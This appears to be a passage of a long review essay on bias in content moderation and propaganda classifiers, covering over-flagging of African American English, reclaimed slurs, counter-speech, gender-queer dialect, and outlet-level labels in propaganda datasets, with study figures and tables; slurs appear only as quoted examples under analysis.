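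The most direct evidence that annotators are a source of the bias comes from an experiment by Sap and colleagues. They took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta datasets and collected five ratings per tweet in each of three conditions. Crowd workers saw either the tweet alone, the tweet with the dialect the detector had assigned to it, or the tweet with its author's likely race. All of them said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

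| AAE tweets | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, could offend someone" | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| "Yes, offends me" | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

With "maybe" counted as half a "yes", the average for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both groups that received extra information. For "offensive to you", only the effect of race was statistically significant, and the average fell from 0.33 to 0.25.

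*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, concludes from this that part of the problem lies in annotation. That seems right, but besides naming a dialect, the instructions told workers that the N-word with "-a" and the suffix "-ass" "are considered harmless in African American English", and gave examples with the answers filled in. Some workers may have learned something about AAE, while others may have just done as they were told or tried not to look prejudiced. The experiment shows that annotators' judgments of AAE depend on what they know about its source, but Sap and colleagues didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it doesn't show how much of the classifiers' over-flagging would disappear.

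Annotators' ignorance of the dialect is a likelier explanation for the over-flagging than prejudice against Black people. In the later survey, racist beliefs explained less than 1% of the variation in ratings of AAE posts.

### Measuring bias with biased labels

The false positive rates in this research are calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct, so they exclude any harmless AAE tweets that annotators mislabeled as harmful.

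Suppose 100 AAE tweets are harmless, but annotators label 40 offensive, mainly the ones with swearwords. A classifier trained on these labels flags 36 of those 40 and 15 of the other 60. Its false positive rate is 25% (15 of 60) when measured against the annotators' labels, but the true rate is 51% (51 of 100) because all the tweets are harmless.

In the earlier satire example, the measured rate stayed correct only because the annotators mislabelled harmless posts at random. Here they mislabel the tweets that the classifier is most likely to flag. So if the labels are biased against AAE in this way, the measured gap is more likely to be too small than too large.

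Researchers could answer much of this with a set of tweets by Black AAE speakers, with labels that other AAE speakers trust. Harris and colleagues noted in 2022 that no such dataset existed.

### Other English dialects

An audit from August 2026 avoids several of these problems by comparing the same content in different dialects. Kim and colleagues, whose retraining experiment showed that a skewed mix of dialects can create a gap by itself, also used their rewritten prompts to test existing safety filters for image generators. They tested the open filters NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's Moderation service, on 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts, each written in standard American English and five other dialects.

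| Dialect | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmless prompts flagged by LatentGuard | Harmful prompts missed by OpenAI Moderation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 15.6% | 3.8% | 70.0% |
| AAE | 32.4% | 8.1% | 73.1% |
| Chicano English | 43.8% | 2.8% | 71.8% |
| Singaporean English | 21.3% | 8.6% | 71.5% |
| Indian English | 15.7% | 1.3% | 70.2% |
| Jamaican English | 8.0% | 6.5% | 74.6% |

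Both open filters over-flagged AAE, but filters do not over-flag every nonstandard dialect. NSFW-T flagged harmless Jamaican English about half as often as standard English, and its rate for Indian English was practically the same. OpenAI's service hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed many harmful ones, and it also missed more in dialects of German and Arabic than in the standard forms. It missed 75.9% of harmful prompts in Bavarian, compared with 68.1% in standard German, and 74.8% in Egyptian Arabic, compared with 72.3% in Modern Standard Arabic.

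LatentGuard also caught more of the harmful prompts when they were in AAE (52.4%) than when they were in standard English (37.3%). Catching a harmful prompt isn't an error, though Kim and colleagues call this over-flagging too. If the difference is unfair, it is because the filter protects less well against the same content in standard English.

A filter might react to any unusual spelling rather than to dialect specifically. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they differed from the originals as much as the dialect versions did, as measured by CLIP, a language-and-image model. For a harmless prompt about a boy in mid-air on a skateboard, NSFW-T gave the original a toxicity score of 0.05, the misspelled version 0.04 and the AAE version 0.92.

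Misspelling never changed NSFW-T's overall rate of false alarms by more than half a percentage point, so it can't explain how that filter treats AAE or Chicano English. It explains much more of the other filters' behaviour. Typing errors alone accounted for 3.1 points of LatentGuard's 4.3-point increase in false alarms for AAE, and for 2.8 points of the 4.6-point increase in harmful prompts that OpenAI's service missed in Jamaican English.

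The audit's weak point is its translations, which GPT-5.4 wrote and no native speakers checked. On CLIP's scale, where 1 means the same, the harmless Chicano English prompts had an average similarity of 0.61 to their originals, compared with 0.56 for two different standard prompts from the same category. CLIP may be bad at reading dialect, and Kim and colleagues found little change in meaning when they translated the prompts back into standard English. Still, the largest gap in the table comes from the translations with the lowest similarity. The harmful Indian English prompts had the opposite problem, with a similarity of 0.97, so it is unsurprising that the filters treated them like the originals.

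Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, found smaller differences when they asked three small language models to rate the toxicity of statements in ten English dialects. On average, a model's accuracy on a dialect was within two to four percentage points of its accuracy on standard English. But a model can be equally accurate on two dialects and still make opposite errors on them, as with the two invented dialects in the opening example. The models also agreed with human ratings only about half the time across all the languages tested.

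### Relabelling through translation

If biased labels cause part of the over-flagging, a team can try to correct the labels or make the classifier ignore dialect. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (Zhou, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches on the Founta tweets, with "abusive" and "hateful" merged into a single "toxic" label.

They tried two main kinds of automatic debiasing. In one, they trained the classifier together with a second model whose only input was the tweet's estimated dialect. The second model makes the predictions that can be made from dialect alone, which reduces the training pressure on the classifier to learn them. They discarded the second model after training. The other kind filters the training data, for example by keeping only the third of the tweets that are hardest for a model to learn.

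To correct the labels, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate the AAE tweets labelled toxic into white-aligned English. If a classifier labelled the translation harmless, they gave the original tweet the same label. One of these tweets complained about people who are bad at texting and ended in "yo ass", which GPT-3 turned into "you". They relabelled 954 of the 8,260 tweets.

| Method | False positive rate on AAE | Tweets by Black authors flagged | Tweets by white authors flagged |
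|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Training with a dialect-only model | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Keeping the hardest third | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

Training with the dialect-only model barely helped. Keeping the hardest tweets lowered the false positive rate on AAE, but it reduced flagging of white authors by a larger proportion, so the ratio between the two groups rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Relabelling did best on both measures and brought the ratio down to 1.53. The classifier's overall F1 score fell from 92.3% to 91.6%, though some of that loss may be desirable because the test labels probably contain the same bias.

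The false positive rate fell by a quarter when only the tweets' labels were changed, which is some of the better evidence that the labels are partly responsible for the over-flagging. *Evaluating Simple Debiasing Techniques in RoBERTa-based Hate Speech Detection Models* also points to the labels, since rebuilding the training set there left the gap about the same.

But Zhou and colleagues only changed labels from toxic to harmless, and only for AAE. Training on such labels would tend to reduce flagging of AAE even if the changes were wrong. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% on average, which suggests that about one in six was wrong. The team didn't report whether the new classifier missed more harmful tweets in AAE. This matters because, as Harris and colleagues point out, Black women and Black LGBT people also face abuse from within the Black community.

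Zhou and colleagues refuse to call white-aligned English "standard" or "general", because they think no dialect should have that privilege. Yet their method clears an AAE tweet only if a classifier rates its translation into white-aligned English as acceptable, and that classifier is trained on white-aligned translations or on the disputed labels themselves. Speakers of AAE have no say in the decision. The translation can also remove the wording that needs judging. In one tweet, GPT-3 replaced the N-word with "guy", which is fine only if the word was friendly rather than an insult.

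Zhou and colleagues accept much of this. They present the method as a demonstration and warn against using it in practice, partly because GPT-3's training data probably contained little AAE. For real datasets, they recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts on the dialect as annotators. This seems the better remedy, because these annotators can judge tweets as written.

Halevy, Harris and colleagues (2021) combine a general classifier with one specialised in African American English (AAE), and report much less bias against AAE authors with little loss of performance. But the designers of any system that treats AAE differently have to decide which users should benefit. Davidson and colleagues ask what should happen when a white user directs the N-word at a Black user. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish that tweet from one using the same words as a greeting between friends.

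## Reclaimed slurs, counter-speech and quoted abuse

A slur can be abuse from a stranger, a greeting from a friend, or part of a quotation of what somebody else said. Philosophers say that someone quoting a word is mentioning it rather than using it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) give the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it.

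### One slur in four sentences

These invented sentences all contain "dyke", a slur for lesbians that some lesbians have reclaimed.

| Sentence | Use or mention? | What a reader would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: "Nobody wants you dykes here." | Use | Who wrote it, and to whom (a lesbian might be teasing her friends) |
| Affection: "Love you dykes, see you Saturday." | Use | Whether the writer is a lesbian and the readers are her friends |
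| Victim's report: "A man on the bus called me a dyke." | Mention | Very little |
| Rebuttal: "'Nobody wants you dykes here' is a vile thing to write." | Mention | Which post it answers |

A classifier that could tell quoting a slur from using one would stop flagging the victim's report and the rebuttal, usually from the wording alone. It would still flag the affectionate sentence, which uses the slur just as the attack does, because whether that sentence is abusive depends on who is talking to whom.

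Mentions can also be harmful. Gligorić and colleagues point out that people disagree about whether it is ever acceptable to mention certain slurs, and that writers can use quotations to hide their own views.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

Some LGBTQ people trade playful insults, which linguists call mock impoliteness, to cope with hostility. In *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) tested how Perspective API scores this kind of talk. They compared tweets by former contestants on the television show *RuPaul's Drag Race* with tweets by white nationalists from a HuffPost list.

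Sulmicelli (2023) reports in *Algorithmic content moderation and the LGBTQ+ community's freedom of expression* that, across 114,000 tweets, the drag queens' accounts had toxicity levels of about 17% to 38%, and the white nationalists' accounts 21% to 29%. Single words without context scored much higher, with 83% for "sissy", 91% for "fag" and 98% for "bitch".

This comparison doesn't give an error rate, though many people cite it as proof of bias. Perspective is meant to measure rudeness, and some drag queens' tweets may really be ruder than those of a polite white nationalist. The lowest-scoring account also belonged to a drag queen. An account's overall score doesn't show how many of its tweets would exceed a threshold such as Talk's 0.8. The tweets that Dias Oliva and colleagues read are better evidence, because Perspective's scores for them didn't account for the different meaning that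 conventionally offensive words had among LGBTQ people.

### Gender-queer writers

In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) made 109 templates from tweets by users with non-binary pronouns in their profiles, and filled each template with eight different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators, two per post, judged whether the post would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets (the in-group), and if the author didn't. The researchers use "gender-queer" for anyone whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people.

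The annotators judged 15.5% of the posts harmful if an in-group author wrote them and 82.4% harmful if an outsider did. Part of this gap comes from the instructions. Nine of the eleven kinds of harm they listed, including pejorative slurs and negative stereotypes, counted only if an outsider wrote the post.

Dorn and colleagues then tested five models and reported precision (the share of flagged posts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful posts that are flagged). If π is the share of posts that are harmful, these can be converted into false positive rates:

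false positive rate = recall × π / (1 − π) × (1 − precision) / precision

For in-group authors, this gives roughly the following rates, rounded to the nearest five points:

| Model | All posts, author not stated | Posts whose wording shows an in-group author, author not stated | All posts, told the author is in-group and given worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Llama 2 | 70% | 45% | 20% |
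| Mistral | 40% | 30% | 10% |

These rates are probably higher than they would be for gender-queer people's tweets in general, because the team chose tweets that another toxicity classifier, Detoxify, had scored as highly toxic.

The middle column covers posts with wording such as "some of us are actually really dumb". The models' false positive rates were lower on these posts than on the full set, either because the models responded somewhat to words like "us" or because the posts were milder. Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models did worst on these posts, since no model's F1 score exceeded 0.24. But the recall figures imply that only 15 of the 464 posts were harmful, and with so few, even a moderate number of false positives gives a low F1 score.

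Telling the models about the author and showing them four worked examples greatly reduced false alarms. Mistral's fell partly because it flagged fewer posts of every kind, and its recall on harmful in-group posts dropped from 65% to 28%. Llama 2's recall fell only from 90% to 78%. The extra context also made the models depend less on the particular slur. Without it, the choice of slur explained at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' labels.

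All these models are old, but newer ones can make the same mistake. GLM-5.3-Flash did so in Wang and Song's test.

### Rebuttals that repeat the abuse

Counter-speech answers or condemns abuse, and often has to repeat it. Gligorić and colleagues collected 1,826 pairs, each a hateful or false statement and a reply to it. One rebuttal in their data begins "The charge that Jews are born greedy arises from medieval stereotypes". The longest run of words that a reply shared with the original averaged between three and four words.

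| Model | Counter-speech flagged as hate speech | Hate speech missed |
|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | 24.4% | 77.8% |
| Perspective API (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4, taught the distinction | 1.6% | 22.4% |

The margins of error for the untaught models are five to ten percentage points. Even so, HateBERT clearly couldn't tell counter-speech from hate speech, since it flagged about the same share of each. The test included no other harmless posts, so it can't show whether the models flag counter-speech more often than, for example, posts about football.

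GPT-4's errors varied with the group under attack. It flagged 12.2% of replies defending Jewish people but only 1.2% of those defending women. GPT-3.5 had a similar pattern, and it caught 98% of the hate speech against Jewish people, compared with 54% of the hate speech against migrants. GPT-3.5 seems to have been more likely to flag text about Jewish people, whether hostile or friendly.

False alarms were more common in replies that contained quotation marks, even though the marks should make a mention easier to spot. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 28.6% of the replies with quotation marks and 7.2% of those without. The 28.6% is probably just two replies out of seven, but the pattern was similar for misinformation, at 25.0% and 9.8%. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people use quotation marks to distance themselves from especially severe language.

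To find out whether confusing use with mention causes these errors, the researchers also asked the models whether each text was a use or a mention. When GPT-4 mistook a mention for a use, it wrongly flagged the reply 15.8% of the time, compared with 4.5% when it got the distinction right. Some replies may simply be hard to understand, which would produce both errors. For hate speech alone, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

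Gligorić and colleagues changed GPT-4's prompt to define use and mention, state that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, and have the model reason through examples step by step. False alarms on counter-speech fell by more than 80%, and the model missed only slightly more hate speech. The drop in correct detections was larger for GPT-3.5 on misinformation, at 27%. Human experts wrote the counter-speech used in the hate speech test, so everyday counter-speech, with its sarcasm and missing punctuation, may be harder to recognise.

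### Do members of the group agree?

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, studied the reclaimed slurs "fag", "bitch" and the N-word. They chose 100 texts for each slur from about 12,000 posts and some existing datasets. LGBTQ people, women and Black people answered seven questions about each text, such as whether the slur was derogatory and whether a moderation model should report the text as hate speech. They answered the reporting question twice, once assuming an in-group author and once assuming an outsider. The team received 21 completed annotation tasks, six to nine for each slur.

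To measure agreement, Chance and colleagues used Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. It was 0.15 for "fag", 0.06 for the N-word and 0.21 for "bitch". These figures appear to be averages over all seven questions, including an optional one that produced almost no agreement. The table shows the reporting question separately. "Distance from Perspective" is the average gap between Perspective's score for identity attacks and the share of annotators who would report the text.

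| Slur | Alpha, in-group author | Alpha, outside author | Distance from Perspective, in-group author | Distance from Perspective, outside author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fag" | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| N-word | 0.17 | −0.06 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| "Bitch" | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Alpha can be low even when people mostly agree. If 95% of all answers are "report" and the rest are scattered at random, any two annotators agree on about 90% of texts, but alpha is close to zero. This may partly explain the negative alpha for the N-word.

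Some of the disagreement is about what words mean and has little to do with values. Several texts used "fag" in the British sense of a cigarette, and one used "bitch" for an actual dog. One annotator took a post's phrase "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense.

Perspective's scores were closer to the judgments about outside authors for two of the three slurs, but this was clear only for the N-word, since the difference for "fag" was only 0.01. Perspective gave every text containing the N-word at least 0.40, whereas annotators were much more lenient if they assumed a Black author. In one post, a victim complained "i hate being called a" followed by the N-word, and Perspective's score was 0.50 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post even from an outsider. Gligorić and colleagues expect similar errors in journalism, teaching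 and legal documents, but they measured only counter-speech.

The distances are rough because they depend on reading Perspective's score as a probability. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, so the scores don't correspond to the share of people who would object.

The sample is also small and unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited through three networks for people in AI research, Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML. They don't claim that their results generalise. Six to nine people are enough to show that members of a group can disagree, but too few to estimate how much the whole group disagrees.

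### Would in-group annotators solve the problem?

The annotators in the gender-queer study knew their community's language and also agreed quite well, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure on which 1 is perfect) of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for outsiders. Black annotators' judgments of the N-word differed greatly from Perspective's scores, which suggests that the annotators' labels contain information the classifier lacks.

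Chance and colleagues reply that group membership isn't enough to produce reliable labels, since their annotators all belonged to the relevant group and still disagreed. It can also be unclear who counts as a member. One trans interviewee thought that gay men had reclaimed "fag", and so considered it out-group language for a trans person.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Dorn and colleagues gave annotators a detailed definition of harm and removed 88 posts on which the two annotators gave opposite answers. Chance and colleagues gave annotators no training and asked what each of them would want a moderation model to do. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, so the instructions could explain much of the difference here too. In-group annotators can probably apply a clear rule consistently, but someone has to choose the rule,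 and the group may disagree about what it should be.

Even perfect labels wouldn't be enough for a classifier that sees only the text. Suppose that posts with some wording are harmful 15.5% of the time when insiders write them and 82.4% of the time when outsiders do, as in the gender-queer study. If insiders write a share g of these posts, the chance that one of them is harmful is

p = 0.155g + 0.824(1 − g)

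When g is 40%, p is 0.56, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags every post, including those by insiders, most of which are harmless. When g is 60%, p is 0.42, so the classifier passes every post, including outsiders' abuse. Better annotators can't fix this, because the correct answer depends on information that isn't in the text.

### Should the classifier know who the author is?

Information about the author helps. When Dorn and colleagues told Llama 2 that an outsider had written a post and gave it worked examples, it caught 81% of the harmful posts, up from 54%. But a platform would need a way to get this information.

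The platform could ask users to register their race, sexuality and gender, but this would create a record that others could misuse. Sulmicelli cites research on Danish asylum cases in which refugees' social media profiles helped determine whether the authorities believed they were LGBTQ. The platform could instead guess these traits. Chance and colleagues oppose this because it supports surveillance, and the guesses could also be poor. For instance, the African American English dialect detector's estimates were only weakly related to writers' self-reported race.

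Relying on what users say about themselves avoids both problems, but anyone can write "as a lesbian" in a profile. If doing so lowered a post's score, people who wanted to abuse lesbians would have a reason to write it. Checking the claims would bring back the privacy problem.

A writer's identity doesn't always show whether their use of a slur is harmful. Members of a group can use its slur to hurt each other, and the gender-queer annotators were more likely to judge an in-group post harmful when the slur labelled another person or a group. Outsiders can have good reasons to repeat a slur, such as objecting to someone else's use of it.

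The conversation seems a better source of evidence. The platform usually has the post that a rebuttal answers. When a friend uses a slur as a greeting, earlier messages and the recipient's reaction reveal a good deal about how it was meant, without anyone having to declare their sexuality. Complaints from third parties are less reliable. One of the people Chance and colleagues interviewed described organising local networks to report abusive accounts en masse, and a hostile group could do the same to a drag queen. A complaint from the person addressed should therefore outweigh even many complaints from strangers.

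## Propaganda detectors and political text

Information about a post's author helps a classifier judge a reclaimed slur. Many propaganda datasets rely on the source much more heavily and label each article by its publisher alone. Every article on a disreputable website, even a weather forecast, is then labeled as propaganda.

### Labelling articles by their outlet

Judging articles one at a time is slow and takes expertise, so researchers often use ratings of whole outlets instead. One source is Media Bias/Fact Check, which rates news outlets for bias, accuracy and propaganda. Researchers download articles from each outlet and give each one its outlet's rating as a source-level label. They then split the articles at random into training and test sets, so most outlets appear in both.

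In their survey of propaganda detection, Da San Martino and colleagues describe two large datasets of this kind. TSHP-17 has 22,580 articles from 11 outlets, two of them propagandistic. QProp has 51,294 articles from 104 outlets, ten of them propagandistic.

In the formula for biased labels, q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p), a blacklisted outlet has a = 1 and b = 0, because every harmless article gets the wrong label and every harmful one the right label. So q is always 1. For a trusted outlet, a = 0 and b = 1, so q is always 0. In both cases a + b = 1, which means the labels contain no information, and a classifier can't learn from any one outlet's labels which of that outlet's articles are propaganda. It can learn only by comparing outlets, which also differ in their usual subjects, spelling and punctuation.

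In one invented article, a blacklisted website reports that a storm will reach the coast at noon. In another, a respected newspaper's editorial calls opponents of a new tax "parasites" and leaves out their main argument.

| | Weather report | Editorial |
|---|---|---|
| Source-level label | Propaganda | Not propaganda |
| Careful reader's judgment | Not propaganda | Propaganda |
| Classifier that recognises outlets | Propaganda | Not propaganda |
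| Classifier that recognises slanted writing | Not propaganda | Propaganda |

If the test set has source-level labels too, the classifier that recognises outlets gets both articles "right" and the better classifier gets both "wrong".

Real datasets contain many such articles. *When Agents Persuade* (Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt, 2026) describes relabelling 500 QProp articles, half of them labelled "propaganda", without looking at the existing labels. The annotators judged 135 articles to be propaganda and 346 not to be, and failed to agree on 19. Only 250 articles were originally labelled "not propaganda", so at least 96 of the 346 had been labelled "propaganda". By the annotators' judgment, then, at least 38% of the "propaganda" labels were wrong. A classifier that agreed with the annotators on every article would score at most 81% against the source-level labels. The annotators' judgment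 is also open to dispute, since their kappa was only about 0.6 before they discussed their differences.

### Testing on unseen outlets

Testing a classifier on outlets it has never seen can show whether it has learned to recognise outlets. *Proppy* (Barrón-Cedeño, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2019) presents a detector that uses features including word frequencies, readability scores and three-character sequences. The character sequences capture punctuation and word endings, which help identify a publisher as well as a writing style. On TSHP-17, Proppy reached an F1 score of 96.7%, compared with 88.2% for an earlier system.

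In a longer paper from the same year, the Proppy team tested several models on unseen outlets. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) reports that error rates in these tests could rise drastically, most of all for the models with the most powerful representations of text. This makes sense, because a model that captures more detail about an article has more ways to identify its publisher.

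Baly and colleagues ran a similar test on classifiers of political leaning, which have the same weakness as propaganda detectors. They collected 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, labelled left, centre or right, and removed the names of authors and outlets. They tested two kinds of model on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets, both with and without other articles from those outlets in the training set.

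| Model | Accuracy, outlets seen in training | Accuracy, outlets not seen |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (an older type of neural network) | 66.2% | 32.3% |
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| Always guessing the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

On unseen outlets, both models did worse than giving the same answer every time. The training set for this test was about a seventh smaller, but that can hardly explain a drop of 43 percentage points. Baly and colleagues also trained BERT to identify which of the 73 outlets had published an article, and it was right 80% of the time.

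They then tried to make the model ignore the outlet. The better of their two methods trains on groups of three articles. The first and second have the same political leaning but come from different outlets, while the third comes from the same outlet as the first but has a different leaning. Training makes the model's representations of the first and second more similar and those of the first and third less similar. This raised BERT's accuracy on unseen outlets to 51.4%. Adding information from the Twitter profiles of each outlet's followers raised it to 72.0%, but that partly brings back the original problem, since the model is again using the publisher to classify the article.

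Only 3.1% of the articles in this collection had a different leaning from their outlet. If that were typical, source-level labels would be accurate enough for many purposes. But an outlet's use of propaganda probably varies more from article to article than its politics does, as the relabelling of QProp suggests. The results of a 2019 contest to detect extremely partisan news also count against source-level labels. Entrants had 754,000 articles with source-level labels and some of a set of 1,273 that people had labelled individually. Baly and colleagues report that all the top systems did best when trained only on the individually labelled articles.

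### "Kiev" and "Kyiv"

In *Exposing propaganda*, Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024) show how easy the task becomes when the same outlets appear in both the training and test data. They compared articles from five websites that watchdogs had identified as sources of pro-Russian propaganda with mainstream reports on Russia and Ukraine. Their best classifiers were 99.7% accurate in both English and French. Even a simple model that only weighed words by frequency reached 98.5% in English and 96.3% in French.

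Some differences between the two groups of French articles had little to do with propaganda. The propaganda sites tended to write "Kiev" and the mainstream press "Kyiv". The mainstream articles contained more commas and more weekday names. They also used the words for "Russian", "invasion" and "war" more, perhaps partly because the researchers collected only mainstream articles that mentioned Russia and Ukraine. Faye and colleagues don't report a test on outlets that were absent from the training data, and two thirds of their propaganda articles came from one site. They warn that the models may have learned shallow features and may not work on other topics.

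The articles also had real differences. Six annotators, including the designers of the experiment, read 95 of the French articles with the web addresses hidden. They rarely called a mainstream article propaganda and never called one "fake news".

The training set has hardly any honest criticism of the West from independent writers, because the propaganda sites oppose Western policy and the comparison articles come from the mainstream press. A classifier could easily learn that an article attacking NATO or the European Union is propaganda. Whether these classifiers did so is unknown.

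### A corpus of phrases

One alternative is to label individual phrases. Da San Martino, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles*, first considered paying crowd workers to judge articles. In preliminary experiments, they found that the average annotator "cannot detach her personal mindset" from the task and is unlikely to recognise propaganda for views she shares. They give no figures, but their observation fits the finding that annotators with racist beliefs see less racism in anti-Black posts.

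They hired professional annotators instead, and gave them definitions of 18 propaganda techniques. They chose techniques that a reader can identify without checking facts outside the article.

| Technique | Meaning | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Using emotionally charged words to influence readers | 2,547 |
| Name calling or labelling | Giving the target a label that readers hate or love | 1,294 |
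| Repetition | Repeating a message until readers accept it | 767 |
| Exaggeration or minimisation | Making something seem bigger or smaller than it is | 571 |
| Doubt | Questioning someone's credibility | 562 |
| Appeal to fear or prejudice | Making readers afraid of the alternative | 367 |
| Flag-waving | Appealing to national or group feeling | 330 |
| Causal oversimplification | Naming one cause where there are several | 233 |
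| Slogans | Using a short, striking phrase | 172 |
| Appeal to authority | Treating an expert's support as proof | 169 |
| Black-and-white fallacy | Presenting two options as the only ones | 134 |
| Thought-terminating cliché | Closing a discussion with a stock phrase such as "it is what it is" | 95 |
| Whataboutism | Answering criticism with a charge of hypocrisy | 76 |
| Reductio ad Hitlerum | Rejecting an idea because hated people like it | 66 |
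| Red herring | Bringing in something irrelevant | 48 |
| Bandwagon | Arguing that everyone else is doing it | 17 |
| Obfuscation | Being vague on purpose | 17 |
| Straw man | Refuting a distorted version of an opponent's view | 15 |

The corpus contains 451 articles, and 82.5% of them come from outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check had rated propagandistic. One website, Freedom Outpost, supplied 133 articles. A classifier trained on labelled phrases instead of whole articles could therefore still learn one outlet's style, just as hate speech classifiers can learn the style of a few prolific authors.

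The annotators worked in two pairs, and both members of a pair read each of its articles independently. Their agreement on which phrases to mark, measured by gamma (where 1 is perfect), was 0.30 in one pair and 0.34 in the other. It was slightly lower when they also had to choose the same technique. Each pair then met with a third person to settle the final labels. The whole job took 395 hours.

Da San Martino and colleagues looked into the low agreement and found that usually one annotator had missed a phrase the other marked; the annotators seldom disagreed about which technique a phrase used. Of the 11,122 instances that only one annotator marked, 5,921 became gold labels after the discussion.

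These figures also allow a rough guess at how many instances both annotators missed. The final corpus has 7,485 instances, so at most 1,564 of them were found by both. If the annotators noticed instances independently of each other, then

missed by both ≈ (found only by one × found only by the other) / found by both

If the two annotators in a pair each contributed half of the 5,921, the estimate is about 5,600. If one contributed three times as many as the other, it is about 4,200. Both figures assume that the annotators' detections were independent. This is doubtful, since some phrases are more conspicuous than others, but dependence of that kind would make the estimate too low. The corpus probably lacks thousands of instances that the annotators would have accepted if somebody had pointed them out.

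### Sermons, editorials and campaign speeches

Loaded language makes up a third of the corpus, but it is not unique to propaganda. An editorial writer who calls a budget cut "cruel" is using emotionally charged words to influence readers. A preacher who warns of damnation appeals to fear, and one who offers only heaven or hell presents just two options. Campaign speeches usually contain slogans, flag-waving or doubts about the opponent. Da San Martino and colleagues illustrate their definitions with examples such as "Make America great again!" and a candidate asking whether a rival is ready to be mayor.

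Some of the corpus is religious writing, including articles from the Remnant, a traditionalist Catholic publication. The annotators marked a prediction of a "winter of persecution of the faithful by their own shepherds" as an appeal to fear, which is a reasonable use of the definition. But if the religious language in a classifier's training data comes mostly from propagandistic outlets, the classifier could wrongly learn to treat words like "faithful" and "shepherds" as signs of propaganda.

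Sermons and campaign speeches are propaganda under the definition from 1938, which requires only a deliberate attempt to influence opinion. Da San Martino and colleagues accept this in their survey, where they call Greta Thunberg's 2019 speech to the United Nations "highly propagandistic" as an example of propaganda with a good aim. By this definition, flagging an editorial isn't necessarily an error, but being propaganda is no reason to remove a text. The problem arises when someone uses the broad definition to label texts and then treats the label as a sign of harm.

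Hristakieva, Cresci and colleagues (2022) came close to doing this in *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media*. They ran Proppy, which was trained on QProp's source-level labels, on tweets about the 2019 British election. The most closely coordinated users had higher propaganda scores than the rest in two communities, tactical voters who wanted to defeat the Conservatives and a small conservative group that accused Labour of antisemitism. The researchers concluded that both communities had features of harmful behaviour. Yet the tactical voters' tweets included "I'm voting Labour for a million green jobs", which is ordinary campaigning. The researchers checked some of Proppy's decisions by hand and were satisfied, but they didn't measure its false positive rate.

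Detectors of individual propaganda techniques can also flag plain reporting. Jose and colleagues trained one on the six most emotive and common techniques and examined its mistakes. It flagged "praying for our state following the earthquake" as flag-waving, and a report that people were wondering when the next earthquake would strike as an appeal to fear. It treated quoted insults that the writer was only reporting as name calling, the same confusion of use and mention that affects counter-speech. It also flagged a sentence about sugar prices "languishing at multi-year lows" as loaded language. Jose and colleagues don't say how common these mistakes were.

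Annotators make this kind of mistake too. *HQP* contains 4,534 tweets that its annotators labelled as propaganda. In *Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection*, Sahitaj, Sahitaj and colleagues (2025) asked a language model to mark the propagandistic phrases in each tweet, and the model found none in 94 of them. The researchers read those 94 and thought 30 did contain fairly clear propaganda, while the rest were mostly news reports, discussion or opinion. So at least 60 or so of the labels, a little over 1%, were probably wrong. The true number could be much higher, because the researchers reread only the tweets in which the model had found nothing.

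The same study shows how hard the techniques are to tell apart in short texts. Three people labelled each of 355 tweets with its main technique, chosen from a list of 14, and their agreement was only 0.12 on Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement rose to 0.59 in a second round, when annotators could see phrases and techniques that the model had suggested. The increase may come partly from better labelling and partly from annotators following the same suggestions.

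### Techniques in Indian news

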